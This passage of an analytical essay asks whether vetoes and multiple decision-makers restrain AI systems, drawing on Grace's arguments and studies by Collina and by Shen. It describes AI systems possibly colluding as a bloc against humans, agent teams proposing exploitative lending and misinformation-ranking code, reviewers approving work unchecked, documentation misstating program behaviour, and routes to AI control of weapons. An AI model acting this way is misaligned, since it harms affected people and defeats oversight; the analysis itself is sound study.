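Grace gives reasons why AI systems might have little freedom of this kind. Much of a person's power comes from their place in society, including rights to own property, vote or hold office, which people may choose not to give AI systems. The systems' earnings may go to their owners. Companies may also avoid giving important jobs to systems whose aims they can't verify.

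These limits are real, but they apply to what the system can do alone, and the company would need them however many directors it had. The company also has a reason to loosen them, because an AI system that must ask before every purchase saves its owner much less work than one that can buy things itself.

The directors could require their approval only for actions that would be hard to reverse. This rule would cover a ten-year contract with a single supplier. It might miss a thousand small orders, each easy to cancel, that together put the other suppliers out of business.

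### A hundred copies and one dissenter

If the directors leave the checking to other AI systems, adding more checkers will help only if their goals differ. A veto player whose goals lie between those of the others is absorbed, meaning it blocks no change that the others wouldn't already block.

Many similar checkers can add little, as the tax line from the earlier examples shows. Suppose taxes are at 0, the middle of the population, and a hundred copies of one AI model each have a veto. Small differences in their instructions have spread their ideal points between 6 and 7. The copy at 6 accepts any policy that is no farther from 6 than the current one, which includes everything from 0 to 10, the top of the line. The other copies accept that whole range too. The hundred vetoes therefore don't prevent an increase to the highest taxes anyone advocates, whereas a single person at 0 with a veto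 would block every increase.

Similar checkers can still catch one another's accidental mistakes, as long as they don't all make the same ones. But two copies of a model that share a blind spot will both miss the same mistakes.

Decision-makers meant to check one another can also make deals, even when their aims differ. Constitutional checks work partly because politicians find it hard to collude, and AI systems may find it easier. They might exchange information in forms richer than language, agree on terms within seconds, or inspect each other's code to confirm that both will keep a bargain. They could then treat one another fairly but act as a bloc towards humans, much like a government without an opposition.

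How likely collusion is depends on details nobody knows yet. Two systems may be unable to prove to each other what code they are running, which would make their promises as doubtful as anyone else's. Developers can also make collusion harder by using unrelated models as critics, giving each only the information its task requires, and clearing its memory between tasks. These precautions cost money, and a developer who isn't worried about collusion may skip them.

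### Competing advisers with different flaws

Differences between AI systems may protect people even if no single system's goals quite match its user's. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) works out when this happens. In one example, a doctor consults AI systems made or sponsored by drug companies. Each system's goals are to get patients good treatment and to get the doctor to prescribe its own company's drug.

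Suppose there are two companies, A and B, and two equally common types of patient. Drug A is better for one type and drug B for the other. The right drug gives a patient 8 units of benefit and the wrong one gives 6. The AI systems can tell the two types apart, but the doctor can't. Each system's utility, the value it places on an outcome, is the patient's benefit plus 3 if the doctor prescribes its company's drug, or minus 3 if she prescribes the rival's. The doctor cares only about the patient's benefit.

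| What the doctor prescribes | Doctor's average utility | Company A's system | Company B's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drug A | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| Always drug B | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| The right drug for each patient | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Each system's utility is highest when the doctor prescribes that system's drug to everyone. But the average of the two systems' utilities equals the doctor's utility in every row, because the bonus for one company cancels the penalty for the other.

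Collina and colleagues' general condition is that the user's utility lies in the convex hull of the AI systems' utility functions, which is the set of all their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that add up to one. In the example, equal weights reproduce the doctor's utility exactly, so it lies in the hull. The condition may also hold approximately, with ε as the largest difference between the user's utility and the weighted average across all actions and circumstances, after allowing for a constant that raises or lowers every score equally.

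In the model, each company first fixes the rule by which its system will answer, as a real company does when it trains and releases a model. The user knows the rules, consults all the systems and decides what to do. Collina and colleagues proved that in every equilibrium she does almost as well as she would with a perfectly aligned system, losing at most 2ε. This version assumes that a perfectly aligned system could have led her to the best action. A second version drops that assumption by having her evaluate all the systems and then use only the one that serves her best.

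The table shows why competition has this effect. If the doctor always prescribed drug A, company B's system would get 4. It could raise that to 8 by telling her truthfully which drug suits each patient, so it would switch to honest advice. Company A's system would do the same if she always prescribed drug B. In general, if honest advice would make the user better off, it also raises the weighted average of the systems' utilities, so at least one system must gain.

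The two systems in this example could not cheat the doctor by colluding either, since any agreement that left both of them better off would benefit her too. But suppose they share an interest that she lacks, such as both companies preferring that she prescribe some drug rather than none. Every weighted average of their utilities then also favours prescribing, so her utility is outside the hull and competition may not correct the bias.

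A shared bias is a serious possibility when developers use similar data and methods. Collina and colleagues show that the condition is likely to hold if many developers aim at the user's utility and miss in random, independent ways. With ten possible actions and ten possible circumstances, their formula implies that 415 systems would be enough for a 95 percent chance that the simple average is always within 0.1 of her utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 1,659 would be enough to get within 0.05. Copies of one model would not count as separate systems because their errors aren't independent.

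Their experiments suggest that fewer systems may be enough with the right weights. They had a language model score 1,000 ethical scenarios and a set of films, using 100 differently worded versions of the same instructions. They compared the film scores with the average rating given by real people, but compared the scenario scores with the same model's answers under the original instructions. With all 100 versions, the best weighted average had a mean squared error about 52 percent lower than the best single version's on the ethical scenarios and 71 percent lower on the films.

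A simple average performed poorly, and on the films it did worse than the best single version. The researchers found better weights by fitting them to the target, which requires already knowing a good deal about what the user wants. The theorem avoids this difficulty, because competition can protect the user even if nobody knows the weights.

Collina and colleagues also calculated the equilibria of small simulated games with up to six AI systems. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and in most of the games adding a second system helped her considerably. Real systems and users may not behave like players in equilibrium. In another example from Collina and colleagues, two systems each act as if the other did not exist, and the user does worse than she could have, even though her utility is in the hull. The theory also assumes that she draws correct conclusions from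 what the systems tell her, and that all users want the same thing.

This is a good argument for having AI systems with different aims, but it is not a test of vetoes, because the doctor decides alone and the AI systems can only advise her. She benefits because she can change her prescription as soon as one of them gives her a reason. If she needed both companies' consent, each could block a switch away from its own drug, even for patients who would do better on the other.

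### Reviewers who approve without checking

A veto player who can't evaluate proposals either lets harmful ones through or, like the responder in Ali and colleagues' model, turns down many good ones.

Checking also takes effort that AI agents do not always make. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether teams of AI agents behave as ethically as a single agent running the same model. Each agent is a language model with an assigned role. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

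In ten of the twelve tasks, the teams acted as business consultancies. Agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern emailed one another and produced a proposal for a client. Shen and colleagues based each of these tasks on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company or individual, so that the profitable course conflicted with an ethical one. In the other two, the teams wrote software. One program recommended news articles, and the other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

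AI models graded the consultancies' proposals for business value and for ethics, using principles from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. Shen and colleagues graded the software by running it and measuring, for example, how many misleading articles it recommended.

In one task, a bank wanted to make more money from lending. Its most profitable customers included poorer households and some minority communities, who often refinanced their loans or paid late fees. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target these customers and suggested programmes to improve their finances instead. A team of agents running the same model proposed finding the customers by zip code, encouraging them to refinance and keeping records to defend the practice against regulators. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and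 0.35, according to Shen and colleagues' blog post about the study.

Across the ten consultancy tasks, single agents using Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale. Single agents refused more often, which explains part of the gap because refusals earned top marks for ethics. The gap was still 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. They also had people rate 74 proposals without knowing which came from teams. Single agents averaged 0.72 and teams 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only one person rated each proposal, so the study can't measure how closely raters would have agreed.

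Some agents in the teams objected, but they had no veto. When one refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and passed the work among themselves. When an agent working alone refuses, the client doesn't get the plan it asked for, but in a team the other agents carried on by default.

The software teams came closer to having vetoes, because agents asked for approval from colleagues who could reject their work. But reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. On the news task, one agent devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and sent it for approval to the agent that ranked the articles. The second agent had written a more balanced method itself, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict.

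On one team, an agent wrote in the documentation that the program would limit misinformation, but a different agent wrote the program, which put the most misleading articles first. Misinformation made up 88 percent of the program's top 50 recommendations, compared with 20 percent for a program written by a single agent.

On the software tasks, single agents scored about 0.95 for ethics, while teams of two, four and eight agents all scored between about 0.75 and 0.85. Shen and colleagues also assembled 90 consultancies at random and found that how the agents were organized made little difference, while the number of agents told to ignore ethics mattered much more. Even a few such agents lowered a team's ethics score. The other agents might have prevented this if each had been able to block the final proposal.

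The results depend heavily on the model. The table shows how far the teams' ethics scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell below those of single agents for Opus 4.1 and the later Opus 4.5.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap, though for GPT-4.1 this was partly because single agents also scored badly. The study's models all date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The study is good evidence that a team of well-behaved agents can behave worse than one of its members would alone, but not that teams generally do.

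The study also does not test vetoes themselves, because no agent could block a consultancy's final proposal and the software reviewers had the same right to reject work in every team. To test vetoes, researchers could give identical agents different powers, so that a single objection stops the work in some teams but not in others. They would also need to vary the starting point. Half of the teams could advise a bank that already exploits its customers, and the other half a bank that treats them fairly. If the theory of policy stability applies to AI teams, stronger vetoes should make both banks less likely to change.

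The cases behind the tasks are also relevant to Grace's comparison with companies. Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle allegations that it had cheated on emissions tests. Wells Fargo agreed to pay $3 billion over sales practices that included opening millions of accounts without customers' permission. Both companies had many managers, but the restraint eventually came from outside regulators. Shen and colleagues chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so we can't tell from them how often a company's own managers stop a harmful plan before anyone hears of it.

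### Compromise, limited effort and divided attention

Someone who thinks many decision-makers make AI safer could accept all of this and reply that the restraint comes from something other than stability.

Having many decision-makers can lead to compromise. If a company's engineers want a safer product and its sales staff want an earlier launch, an AI system that needs the support of both has to find a plan that each can accept. The result may be more moderate than what either group would have chosen alone. This protects the public only if the system also needs the support of the people who could get hurt, or of someone who speaks for them. Otherwise, engineers and sales staff can agree on a plan that passes the risk to customers.

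To support this reply, researchers would need to measure how closely the plans match what the affected people want. They could give the same AI system either one supervisor or several with opposing aims, then compare the match in each case. Counting the plans that supervisors rejected would not be enough, just as counting laws cannot show whether policy is moderate.

A second possibility is that AI systems won't pursue their goals very hard. Grace describes a range of systems that might keep a room at 68 degrees, from an ordinary thermostat to a system that takes every worthwhile opportunity to control the temperature. The latter might upgrade the house, pay for research and build a mining empire. She uses "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes towards a goal without being a perfect maximizer, including people.

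Grace thinks customers may prefer AI systems nearer the thermostat's end. A relentless system does more damage when its instructions are slightly wrong, and employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. An AI system asked to make a supermarket chain profitable might forecast demand and plan new branches without ever considering how to manipulate the whole population.

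If she is right, the restraint comes from how the system works, and a company with a single decision-maker would benefit from it just as much. The test is whether AI systems continue to ignore effective but harmful opportunities as they become more capable, especially when competitors are taking them. An organization might also search harder than its members do alone. On the sepsis task in Shen and colleagues' study, single agents mostly relied on one simple method, while teams tried a wider range. The teams found most of the cheapest treatment policies, which also missed the most cases of sepsis.

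A third possibility is that large organizations have too much to think about to push any one goal to its limit. A chief executive dealing with a lawsuit, a product recall and a merger has little time left for an elaborate scheme to dominate the market. But AI could remove this constraint, because a company could run more copies of the system when a project needed more attention.

Divided attention can also make an organization overlook ethical problems. In Shen and colleagues' consultancies, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents responsible only for web searches or financial projections simply did their tasks. Anyone relying on divided attention to limit harm would need to show that busy organizations abandon harmful projects more readily than they abandon safeguards, and that this holds when AI systems do most of the work.

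Grace notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with a mathematician as brilliant as John von Neumann working on it. An AI system somewhat cleverer than any human might likewise need many helpers, each of whom could refuse. How much protection this offers depends on how easily the system could replace those who refused, including with other AI systems.

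Vetoes do protect a good status quo, and in some cases that is what people need from them. Suppose no AI system controls a country's nuclear weapons, and giving an AI system control would require the consent of several officials who don't answer to one another. Humans keep control of the weapons as long as any one of the officials refuses, even if the others have been persuaded or bribed.

Supporters of such a rule don't have to predict an AI system's goals, but they do have to show that the present arrangement is worth keeping, that an AI system could not gain control by another route, and that the officials would recognize a request for control. For example, a military might ask the officials to approve only a faster warning system, then rely on it so completely that the humans in charge no longer have time to disagree with it.
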